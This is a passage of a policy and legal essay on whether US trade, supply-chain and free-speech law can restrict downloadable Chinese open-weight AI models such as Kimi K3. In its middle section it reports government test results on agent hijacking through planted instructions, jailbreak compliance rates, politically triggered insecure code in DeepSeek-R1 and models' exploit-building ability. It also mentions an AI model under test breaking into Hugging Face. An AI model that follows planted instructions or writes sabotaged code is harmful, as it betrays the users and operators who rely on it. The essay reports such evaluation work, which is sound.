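# Can US restrictions reach downloadable Chinese AI models?

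## What separates a hosted AI service from downloadable weights

DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and other Chinese AI developers publish many of their models as files that anyone can download, alter and run. American businesses have adopted them because they are cheap and perform nearly as well as the best American systems. The US government can block Americans from using a Chinese app, and it can order a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's own computers. It is much less clear whether the government can lawfully stop Americans from copying and using files that are already public, or whether such an order would work. US restrictions reach the businesses that provide a Chinese model to users far more easily than the model itself, and they cannot recall copies that people already have.

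### Three routes from Moonshot to an American user

Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was available only as a hosted service for its first eleven days. Users reach a hosted service through an app, a website or a programming interface, while the model runs on someone else's computers. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). On 27 July the company published the weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reported that they were posted on Hugging Face, a model repository (a site that stores weights and distributes them for download). This made K3 an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download under a licence the developer chooses. K3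 has 2.8 trillion weights, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes.

An American can use K3 through Moonshot's app. The app sends each question to computers that Moonshot runs or rents, and they send back the answer. No part of the model reaches the user's phone. Moonshot sees both the question and the answer, and it can change the model version, block a customer or close the service.

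The same person might use a US host, an American cloud or inference company that has downloaded the weights, runs them on its own machines and sells access. Using it feels much like using the app, but the prompts go to the American company, not to Moonshot. Moonshot keeps some control through its licence, which requires any company that sells models as a service and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months to sign a "separate agreement" before commercial use, on terms that customers might never see, as Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* points out.

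The user can also download the files and run them. At 1.56 terabytes, K3 is far too large for a laptop, so it would have to run on a company's own servers or on computing power leased from a cloud provider. Neither the developer nor a separate host is then involved, and only the user sees the data. Airbnb's arrangement falls between this and using a US host. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models on an American provider's infrastructure, where one assistant handles roughly 80,000 guest and host interactions a day. Airbnb had paid no Chinese developer for the models.

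On every route, whoever controls the computer also sees the data and decides whether the model stays on.

Airbnb's customised versions are derivative models, made by further training, compressing or merging another model's weights, and their origin is hard to trace. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, warns that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing where it came from. A derivative's name can also suggest the wrong origin. DeepSeek trained existing smaller models, including one from the American Llama family, on answers from its large R1 model. People call the results "R1 models", although their weights didn't come from R1.

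### Switching off a service

The Commerce Department showed in June 2026 how much control a government has over a model that runs on one company's computers. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, received a directive to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own staff. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers worldwide because it could not verify each user's nationality in real time. Anthropic complied the same day, but its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects to the reasoning. The company understood the government's concern to be a narrow method of bypassing Fable's safeguards, and did not think this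 justified recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use.

That directive concerned exports of an American model, and restricting Chinese models inside the United States would require other legal grounds. But it still illustrates how a hosted service can be cut off. A single letter to the company ended everyone's use because every user depended on machines the company controlled. A letter to Moonshot could not do the same to K3 now, even if Moonshot wanted to comply, because the company has no connection to copies on other people's servers.

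A developer controls a model's weights only until it publishes them. In August 2026, Z.ai held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks to test and strengthen safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported the delay.

Defenders can also benefit from a model that doesn't depend on an outside operator. After an OpenAI model under test broke into Hugging Face in 2026, the repository asked a closed American model to help analyse the intrusion. The closed model's guardrails treated the request as hacking and blocked it. Hugging Face then did the analysis with Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own infrastructure, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026).

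### Which risks stay behind and which travel with the file

Much of the public worry about Chinese AI concerns the hosted service. A Chinese operator receives whatever users type and can change the model's behaviour at any time. Its app may also be badly built. According to VentureBeat, the security firm Wiz found an exposed DeepSeek database in January 2025, and NowSecure found vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app. These problems disappear when the model runs entirely on American hardware, because no data flows to China and nobody in Beijing can alter the answers before they reach the user.

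However, a US host does not necessarily check the models it hosts. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* identifies only one major provider, Microsoft, that ever publicly claimed to have specifically tested a Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft now states in its documentation that it has not evaluated models it does not sell directly, including the Chinese open-weight ones, and it leaves the risk assessment to the customer.

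Other risks come with the weights themselves: weak safeguards, susceptibility to hijacking, slanted answers and possibly backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input. Most of the public evidence comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models.

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It ran the DeepSeek weights locally rather than through the company's programming interface, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so the results describe the downloadable weights. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the Chinese models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. In an attack CAISI calls agent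 hijacking, someone plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page, to make the agent leak data or run malicious code. R1-0528 was 12 times more likely than the American models to follow such instructions. When given a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky*, which gives these figures, also reports that the DeepSeek models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives at four times the American rate.

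A finding about R1 is weak evidence about Chinese models as a class, because later models vary in capability, security and political slant. CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June 2026, with overall abilities similar to those of an OpenAI model six months older. In the full assessment, CAISI found GLM-5.2 potentially more robust against hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated, though it still helped develop cyberattacks. CAISI found Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English.

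According to the GLM-5.2 assessment, people who host an open-weight model themselves can also circumvent its safeguards, however well it resists clever prompts. This matters for any ban, and it is true of American open-weight models too. The safeguards can be circumvented because the weights are public, whereas a model's tendency to be hijacked or to distort history depends on how its developer trained it.

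CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), jointly tested K3's hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) first appeared on 23 July, four days before the weights were released, so the institutes cannot have run the public download. One of their two tests, ExploitBench, contains 41 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and measures how far a model gets towards a working attack. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never reached the most severe outcome, arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. The strongest models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

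The other test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, in 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the most capable American models to step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, which made the attack easier for every model. The testers switched off the system-level safeguards on the closed American models to measure their full ability, so the figures do not show what an ordinary customer could get those models to do. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

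K3 trailed the frontier in July, but that offers limited reassurance now. UK AISI estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, and it planned to retest K3 once the weights were out. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model deemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

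The nearest thing to evidence of a hidden trigger comes from *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike. The researchers ran the raw weights of the full DeepSeek-R1 so that no filter in the app or interface could affect the result. They combined each of 50 coding tasks with 121 variations of a phrase about who the code was for, such as a financial institution or a group run by Uyghurs. They sent each of the 6,050 prompts five times, for a total of 30,250 per model, and another language model graded the security of the code.

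Without any such phrase in the prompt, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. When the prompt said the customer, an industrial control system, was in Tibet, the rate rose 8.2 percentage points to 27.2%. This is a relative increase of about 43%, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%". The grader agreed with a human on 91% of a sample of 85 answers. Its errors could produce a gap this large only if they were spread unevenly across the prompts.

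R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, the spiritual movement banned in China. In some of those cases, its visible reasoning laid out a detailed plan for the task before the final answer declined it. Since there was no outside filter, the refusals must come from the weights. CrowdStrike still thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training for political conformity left R1 with negative associations to certain words, which affected unrelated work. The smaller Llama-based version often showed the effect more strongly, so the effect can pass to a new model through training on R1's answers alone.

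### What Washington has considered and done

Officials have looked for a response to these models since at least 2025. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, published in July 2026 and resting on unnamed sources, describes four measures that the administration weighed in 2025 and dropped:

- The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI labs on its Entity List, which requires a licence for exports of US-controlled items to the parties named on it.
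- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered an advisory that would have discouraged American companies from using the labs' technology.
- The White House considered an executive order allowing companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.
- Commerce circulated draft rules that would have turned its supply-chain powers on Chinese open-weight models.

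Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation killed all four, though some of those officials have since left. In June 2026 an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Z.ai was already on the list, but American coding tools had still incorporated its models.

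K3 revived the argument within days. Officials floated an emergency declaration under trade law, disclosure requirements and warning letters from regulators. A group of 179 AI companies, which OpenAI, Google and Amazon later joined, urged the administration not to restrict Chinese open-weight models. The White House settled on a narrower complaint, endorsing open weights in general but accusing Moonshot of covert distillation, or training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that for such conduct "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table", according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*. Moonshot denies the charge, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert has argued that Fable 5 came out too late to have mattered much.

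The administration's AI framework, agreed in August, explicitly leaves released open models alone, but Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* described the approach to Chinese open models as far from resolved. The firmest federal action so far covers only the government's own systems. An order of 24 July, which became public in October, requires civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove them. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) noted that the threatened Entity List designations over distillation had not come by mid-October.

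As of early December 2026, the United States has no general ban on downloading, sharing or running Chinese open-weight models. The House committees' report of 20 November makes 12 recommendations, which focus on particular uses and on building an American alternative. They include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions of critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

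## Which trade and supply-chain powers cover a free download

Most of the powers now proposed against Chinese models come from laws and rules that Congress and federal agencies wrote for goods, payments, contracts and apps. An American who downloads free weights from Hugging Face pays nobody and deals only with an American company. A US host that sells access to the same weights has customers, revenue and sometimes a contract with the Chinese developer. The host is therefore a much easier target, although the government's strongest power against it has an exemption that could protect the host.

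### Does a Chinese company own anything in the file?

The broadest power is in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 statute that presidents use to impose sanctions. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" largely from abroad. He may then "prevent or prohibit" the acquisition, use, transfer or importation of "any property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest". Downloading a file means acquiring it, and running it means using it. It is less obvious that DeepSeek or Moonshot still has a property interest in a copy that passes from one American computer to another.

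The closest precedent is a court ruling on Tornado Cash, open-source software that mixes cryptocurrency deposits so that outsiders cannot trace them. The Treasury Department sanctioned it in 2022 because North Korean hackers had laundered stolen money through it. The sanctions covered at least 20 programs on the Ethereum blockchain that nobody, including their creators, could change or remove. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its authority. The judges reasoned that the programs were not property, because property must be something a person can own, and an owner can exclude others from using it. The developers had permanently given up control in 2020, in a procedure with more than 1,100 participants, so no one could keep anyone else from using the programs.

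Moonshot is in a similar position with K3, since it cannot recall the weights or stop a copy from running. But Hugging Face can delete K3 from its servers, and anyone with a copy can erase it, whereas nobody could remove the Tornado Cash programs from the blockchain. The Fifth Circuit also distinguished the programs from patents and copyrights, which people own, and Moonshot claims a copyright in K3. It is doubtful that US copyright law protects weights, because the law requires a human author and an automated training process computes the numbers. If a court found no valid copyright, the government could identify little Chinese property in a free download.

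The licence determines what rights a developer keeps after releasing a model. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a standard text that lets anyone use, change and sell the software as long as they keep the copyright notice, so DeepSeek has almost nothing it could enforce. The licence on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page begins with a similar grant but reserves more rights. A host needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if its revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $20 million. Any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the name "Kimi K3". Willison notes that the licence for the earlier Kimi K2 added only the display requirement. Neither of the K3 conditions applies to internal use, so someone who downloads K3 and runs it privately has no further dealings with Moonshot.

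A US host above the $20 million threshold has to negotiate with Moonshot, a Beijing company, and Treasury's sanctions rules count "contracts of any nature whatsoever" as property. Interconnected, a technology blog, calls the threshold "comically low" because almost all cloud platforms that resell models exceed it. *Van Loon* would not help such a host much. The Fifth Circuit refused to treat the Tornado Cash programs as contracts because there was no other party, but here Moonshot is the other party. The American data company Databricks offers Kimi models to its customers and describes them in its terms as "proprietary models developed by Moonshot", which would make it awkward to argue in court that Moonshot has no interest in them.

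Anyone hosting R1 needs no such contract, so the government would have to rely on DeepSeek's copyright alone. That might be enough outside the Fifth Circuit, since the statute requires only "any interest". But even in the Tornado Cash case, the Treasury told Americans they could still interact with the open-source code as long as they did not use it to move money.

### The exemption for information

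Even if there is a Chinese property interest in a model, IEEPA may not allow restrictions on downloading it, because the statute denies the president any authority to "regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly" the import or export of "any information or informational materials". The exemption applies "regardless of format or medium of transmission", whether or not the exchange is commercial. Congress added it in 1988, after the government had seized magazines and books from embargoed countries and restricted how Americans could pay for Cuban publications. In 1994, Congress extended the list of examples to newer media, including CD-ROMs.

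Two courts applied the exemption to TikTok in 2020. The Commerce Department had barred American companies from distributing the app in their stores, hosting it or carrying its traffic. It had also prohibited any use of the app's "constituent code" in software developed or accessible in the United States, which is close to what a ban on using model weights would require. The department argued that it was regulating transactions between businesses, not directly prohibiting anyone from downloading or using the app. Both courts blocked the prohibitions in preliminary rulings, but for different reasons.

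Three TikTok creators brought *Marland v. Trump* (2020) in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania. The judge found that the prohibitions indirectly regulated informational materials, whatever the department intended, because they would stop more than 100 million Americans from exchanging videos.

In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (December 2020), a federal judge in Washington looked instead at the government's stated goals. He reasoned that IEEPA might allow the government to shut down the *New York Times* for smuggling drugs alongside its newspapers, but not in order to stop the flow of news, even if it did so by forbidding banks and ink suppliers to deal with the paper. The Commerce Department had named Chinese propaganda as one of the two threats it wanted to stop, and the judge found that the ban would probably violate the exemption. President Biden revoked the TikTok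 order in 2021, before an appeals court could choose between the two tests.

Under the Washington test, the president's stated reason for an order against Chinese models could decide the case. If he cited CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's models repeat Communist Party narratives, he would be targeting information. The order would be easier to defend if he cited the models' susceptibility to hijacking instead. Under the Pennsylvania test, the reason hardly matters. A ban on downloading K3 would keep the file out of the country, so the case would depend on whether the file is information.

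In 2020 the government did not dispute that TikTok videos were information, but it would surely dispute that model weights are. It could describe a weights file as a tool, closer to an engine part than to a book, because nobody reads it. In *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), the Third Circuit gave this argument some support by upholding the conviction of a chemical engineer who had marketed software to Iranian buyers. But the court did not say that software falls outside the exemption. According to the Pennsylvania court, the Third Circuit distinguished mass-produced material, which the president may not regulate, from material made to one buyer's specifications, which he may.

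Under that distinction, the public K3 release looks protected because everyone who downloads it gets the same file, but a version that Moonshot tuned for a single American customer would not be. Whether a host's separate agreement with Moonshot is protected would depend on its terms. If it only sets a price for using the public weights, a ban on paying Moonshot would resemble the old limits on paying for Cuban publications, which Congress meant to end. If Moonshot also promises custom engineering, the president could probably prohibit that part.

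The government could also argue that the exemption protects only imports and exports, and that an American who copies K3 from an American server imports nothing. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the order would aim to keep a Chinese company's files away from Americans, and Congress added the word "indirectly" to stop the president from restricting imports by such means.

The exemption excludes items that other laws already control for export, but this exclusion concerns material leaving the country and adds no power over weights arriving from China. The outcome may depend more on the First Amendment. The 1994 conference report on the exemption described it as covering information "protected under the First Amendment", so a court would struggle to interpret the statute without deciding whether weights are speech. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a June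 2026 lawsuit over the Anthropic directive in which the plaintiff argues that a model and its outputs are informational materials.

The Supreme Court's recent decision on tariffs changes little here. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Court held that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs, because a tariff is a tax and the statute never mentions taxes. The majority contrasted tariffs with actions the statute allows, such as "blocking imports" and "prohibiting transactions", and cited a 2001 order that blocked diamonds from Sierra Leone. It expressly declined to define the limits of the power to regulate imports. According to The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Tariffs Core to Trump Economic Agenda*, the dissenters observed that nobody disputed the president's power to impose quotas or total embargoes. An import ban on Chinese models therefore remains possible in principle,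 subject to the exemption.

### Commerce's supply-chain rules

In 2025, the Commerce Department considered using its information and communications technology and services (ICTS) rules against Chinese open-weight models. The rules cover acquiring, importing, transferring, installing, dealing in or using such technology. Commerce can prohibit a transaction if the technology comes from a company subject to a foreign adversary's jurisdiction and poses an "undue or unacceptable" risk to national security.

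Downloading and hosting K3 both fit this definition fairly well, because a person who downloads it acquires software that a Chinese company developed, and a US host deals in that software. The rules also focus on who developed or supplied the technology, so Commerce does not have to show that Moonshot controls each copy.

But Commerce draws this authority from an emergency that President Trump declared under IEEPA in 2019, and it cannot use the rules to do what IEEPA forbids. The transaction must still involve property in which a foreign party has an interest, and IEEPA's exemption for information applies. The TikTok prohibitions that the two courts blocked relied on the same emergency declaration.

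Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes two earlier ICTS actions as templates. In one, in June 2024, Commerce prohibited the products of a single company, the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky. It reasoned that Russian law could compel Kaspersky to help the intelligence services and that antivirus software has privileged access to a user's computer. The decision did not depend on how well the software worked. Commerce could make a similar finding about Moonshot and bar American firms from hosting its models or sending traffic to its servers.

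The Kaspersky case is a closer precedent for restricting a hosted service than a downloaded file. Antivirus software needs regular updates, which Commerce cut off. A downloaded copy of K3 needs nothing more from Moonshot and gives the company no access to the computer it runs on. Commerce also did not penalise Americans who kept using Kaspersky products they already had. If it treated K3 the same way, hosts would have to stop selling access, but people who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them.

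The second template is a January 2025 rule on connected vehicles, which applies to a category of technology rather than a named company. The rule, *ICTS Supply Chain* (2025), bars carmakers from knowingly importing or selling vehicles that contain certain software from Chinese or Russian developers. The ban covers only software that helps run the vehicle's wireless connections or automated driving. Carmakers must investigate their suppliers and certify to Commerce that they comply. An equivalent rule for AI would probably put these duties on hosts and software vendors rather than on individual users.

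The vehicle rule exempts open-source software, which it defines as software whose "human-readable source code is available in its entirety" for people to use, study, change and redistribute. If Commerce copied this wording into a rule on AI, the exemption probably would not cover weights. Weights are numbers that no human can read as source code, and a developer can publish them without the data and code that produced them. The small programs that load and run the weights would qualify more easily.

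Even if weights counted as source code, many commercial derivatives would lose the exclusion, because it does not cover open-source software that a company has "modified for proprietary purposes and not redistributed or shared". For example, a company that customises Qwen and keeps the result private would lose the exclusion.

Another exclusion in the vehicle rule could matter more. It exempts software components that suppliers made before 17 March 2026, provided that no company under a foreign adversary's control maintains or alters them afterwards. A published weights file almost always meets that condition, because the developer releases a new model instead of changing the copies people already have. An AI rule with a similar cut-off date would exempt every Chinese model released before that date. But both exclusions apply only to vehicles, and Commerce could leave them out of an AI rule.

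### Why the Entity List points the wrong way

The Entity List governs exports to the companies on it, but downloading a Chinese model is an import. Listing a Chinese company does not forbid Americans to receive its software, and Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* calls using export controls against imports "puzzling".

Published files also largely fall outside the export rules, which do not apply to software that its developer has made publicly available without restricting further distribution (15 CFR 734.7). The Harvard Law Review essay compares this exclusion to IEEPA's exemption for information and traces both to First Amendment values. An American who publicly posts an improved version of a Z.ai model would therefore generally not need an export licence, even though Z.ai can download it. However, a US host that privately sent Z.ai its own engineering know-how might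 need one.

A listing does little to stop downloads, as the case of Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) shows. Commerce listed the company in January 2025, but Hugging Face and the coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have still used its models.

A listing might cut off access by making companies cautious, though it would not legally require them to drop the listed company's products. A bank or defence contractor may drop them anyway, and a cloud provider may not want to be seen signing an agreement with the company. This could hurt K3, since large hosts need Moonshot's consent to sell it. But a listing would not prohibit that agreement. To prohibit it, the government would need Treasury sanctions, which Bessent threatened alongside the Entity List and which would raise the IEEPA problems again.

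### The TikTok statute

In 2024 Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act (PAFACA), which required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose American distribution and hosting. Wang and Lee's *The Exception That Persists* describes the act as the first federal statute that could remove a major social media platform from the domestic market. The act makes it unlawful to "distribute, maintain, or update" a "foreign adversary controlled application", and the Supreme Court upheld it in 2025. PAFACA does not depend on IEEPA, so IEEPA's exemption for information does not limit it.

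The definitions fit AI poorly, though. PAFACA names TikTok and its owner, ByteDance, and lets the president add other companies that a foreign adversary controls. Such a company must operate a website or application with more than a million monthly users, where people have accounts and can view content that other users create. DeepSeek's app has accounts, but a user's conversation with a chatbot is normally private. The president would have a better case against an AI app with a public feed.

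A weights file fits the definition even less. It has no accounts or feed, and DeepSeek does not operate the copies on other people's computers. When a US host builds a website around the model, the operator is an American company that no foreign adversary controls.

### What Congress could add

Congress could remove several of these obstacles with a new law. In *Van Loon*, the Fifth Circuit said that updating IEEPA for modern technology was Congress's job. A statute could cover weights by name, whether or not anyone owns them, and override the exemption for information. It could also prohibit specific activities, such as selling access to a Chinese model, without making it illegal to have a copy.

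Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed a much blunter law in January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released R1. His bill, which Congress has not passed, would have banned imports of AI technology and intellectual property developed or produced in China, starting 180 days after enactment. The ban depended on where the technology came from, not who owned it, so it would have avoided the property dispute.

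A ban on "importation" might still not cover downloads. In 2015, in *ClearCorrect v. ITC*, the Federal Circuit held that the International Trade Commission's power over imported "articles" did not extend to digital files sent electronically. That ruling complicates a suggestion in Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* that American developers take their distillation complaints to the commission, which can exclude infringing imports. Hawley's bill covered "technology" and "intellectual property", broader terms than "articles". But once the first copy of K3 reached an American server, a court would still have to decide whether the next person to download it from there had imported anything. It would face a similar question about a derivative that an American company trained in California from Chinese weights.

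Congress could settle both points by prohibiting the distribution or use of Chinese weights and their derivatives in the United States. A more direct prohibition would require a court to decide more directly whether the First Amendment allows it.

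## Whether the First Amendment protects sharing model weights

The First Amendment limits Congress as well as the president, so a new statute could clear away the trade-law obstacles and still fall to a free-speech challenge. The argument that Americans have a constitutional right to share Chinese weights has four premises:

- Computer code can be speech.
- Weights are relevantly like the code that courts have protected.
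- Americans may share and receive speech that comes from abroad.
- A ban would fail the test that courts apply to limits on speech.

Courts have mostly accepted that code can be speech and that Americans may receive foreign speech. The argument that the First Amendment protects sharing model weights is weakest on whether weights are speech, which no court appears to have decided.

### Code as speech

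As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method he called Snuffle. He described it in an academic paper and in fewer than four printed pages of source code, the form of a program that programmers can read. When he asked the State Department whether he could publish Snuffle, officials told him it was a munition and he needed an export licence.

After Bernstein sued in 1995, the government moved encryption controls to the Commerce Department. Its rules treated posting encryption software on the internet as an export unless whoever posted it blocked foreign access. They exempted source code printed on paper but required a licence to export the same text on a floppy disk.

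In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled 2–1 for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Judge Betty Fletcher's opinion treated the licence as a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before publishing. Officials could refuse a licence on broad national security or foreign policy grounds. They faced no deadline once they referred an application to the president, and no court could review a refusal. Fletcher found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations, and that code does not lose protection just because it can also run on a computer.

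She kept the holding narrow, writing that much software is surely not expressive and giving no opinion on object code, the machine-readable form that a computer executes. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented, arguing that most people who obtain encryption code want to encrypt messages and have no interest in discussing the code.

The ruling lasted less than five months. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion and voted to rehear the case before a larger panel (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The rehearing never took place. Commerce issued a new rule in January 2000 that exempted publicly available source code, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, and both sides asked to return to the trial court. At a hearing in 2002, a government lawyer promised not to enforce several of the remaining provisions. The trial judge relied on those promises and dismissed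 the case without deciding whether the rules were constitutional (*The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed*, 2003).

*Bernstein* therefore binds no court, although judges still consult its reasoning. That reasoning is most useful against a licensing scheme. If Commerce made Hugging Face seek approval before posting each Chinese model, with vague criteria and no deadline, the scheme would have the defects Fletcher identified. A flat ban would avoid those defects, so a court would have to judge it on other grounds.

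The leading surviving precedent is *Junger v. Daley* (2000), brought by Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs for a course on computers and the law. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Chief Judge Boyce Martin, who wrote the opinion, compared code to a musical score, which most people also cannot read. In his view, a court should consider what the code does at a later stage, when it weighs the government's reasons for regulating it. The Sixth Circuit sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules could stand.

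Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, posted a program that unlocked the encryption on DVDs. Film studios sued him under a copyright law that bans distributing such tools. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that both source code and object code can be speech when one programmer passes them to another, but it still upheld an order that barred Corley from posting the program or knowingly linking to sites that offered it. The judges reasoned that the law targeted the program's ability to unlock DVDs, not the information it conveyed to readers.

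The Second Circuit applied intermediate scrutiny, the usual test for a law that limits speech for reasons unrelated to its content. The government must show that the law serves an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

In February 2026 the Third Circuit made it harder for publishers of code to reach that test. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for 3D-printing guns, and New Jersey had made it a crime to give such files to residents who are not licensed manufacturers. Judge Cheryl Krause's opinion in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) rejected the idea that all code is automatically speech. She noted that robbing a bank can teach people how to rob banks, but nobody has a free-speech right to do it. Anyone claiming protection must show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. Courts should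 consider the code's technical form, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, the code's purpose and what it conveys.

The Third Circuit dismissed the case because Defense Distributed had barely explained what its gun files contained or how people used them, and had turned down a chance to add the missing facts. The court did not hold that gun files are unprotected.

In Blackman and Flores's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), the company's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to resolve the conflict with *Junger*. They point out that a federal court in Florida adopted the Third Circuit's test within about two weeks. The Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) shows that New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November. As of early December, the justices had not announced whether they would take the case.

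### Numbers that nobody reads

Snuffle is a poor analogy for a large language model. Bernstein wrote it for other cryptographers to read, and it could not encrypt anything until someone added a missing component. A programmer would learn almost nothing from reading K3's weights.

*Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) argues that the First Amendment should not protect model weights. A Lawfare essay agrees, and disputes the position of a group led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla. The group had relied on the source-code cases to warn that export controls on weights could "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue".

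The government has good arguments under the Third Circuit's test. Weights are closer to object code than to source code, and most people who download them want to run a model. Krause also compared code to aeronautical charts, which courts have treated as products, like a compass, even though they convey information. The government could argue that a weights file is a product too.

The better arguments for protection depend on how people use the weights. Researchers share them so that others can check, alter and build on their work, which is close to the peer review that Fletcher valued in source code. CrowdStrike needed R1's raw weights to show that the model's political refusals did not come from an outside filter. *Corley* supports this argument because the Second Circuit protected object code that passes between programmers. But an object does not become speech because people can learn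 from it; otherwise, a virus sample would be speech. The claim is stronger for a developer who publishes weights with a technical paper so that readers can test its findings.

Another argument is based on what the model produces. A second Lawfare essay describes a large language model as trained on a body of speech, with weights that reflect the statistical properties of that speech. In 2000 the Second Circuit denied protection to software that gave futures traders buy and sell signals, because customers were supposed to follow them without thinking. A person who reads a chatbot's answer, by contrast, decides what to make of it. When the same model works as an agent and runs commands on its own, no person judges its output before it takes effect. The weights could therefore have a claim to protection when used for a chatbot but not when used for an agent.

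It is also unclear whose speech a chatbot's answer is, because nobody at Moonshot wrote it. Users can avoid this problem by relying on their own right to speak and to obtain information. The Supreme Court has protected materials used for speech even when they express nothing by themselves. In 1983, it struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. But Minnesota had singled out the press, and a ban on Chinese models would leave Americans with many other models to write with.

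In its petition, Defense Distributed says its gun files do not run by themselves and are "mere information stores" until someone adds software, equipment and judgement. A weights file likewise does nothing until a separate program loads it. If the Supreme Court accepted this argument for gun files, Hugging Face could make much the same case for K3.

The AI speech cases now in the courts do not settle whether the First Amendment protects sharing model weights. In one, Elon Musk's xAI is challenging a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law, and the case is on appeal, according to LawAI. The case concerns whether a state can force a developer to speak, so a ruling for xAI would not establish that weights are speech.

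Courts will probably protect particular uses of weights, such as publishing them as part of research, before they protect every weights file. This matters because a law that restricts no speech needs only a rational justification, which almost any plausible security concern would provide.

### Foreign speech and American plaintiffs

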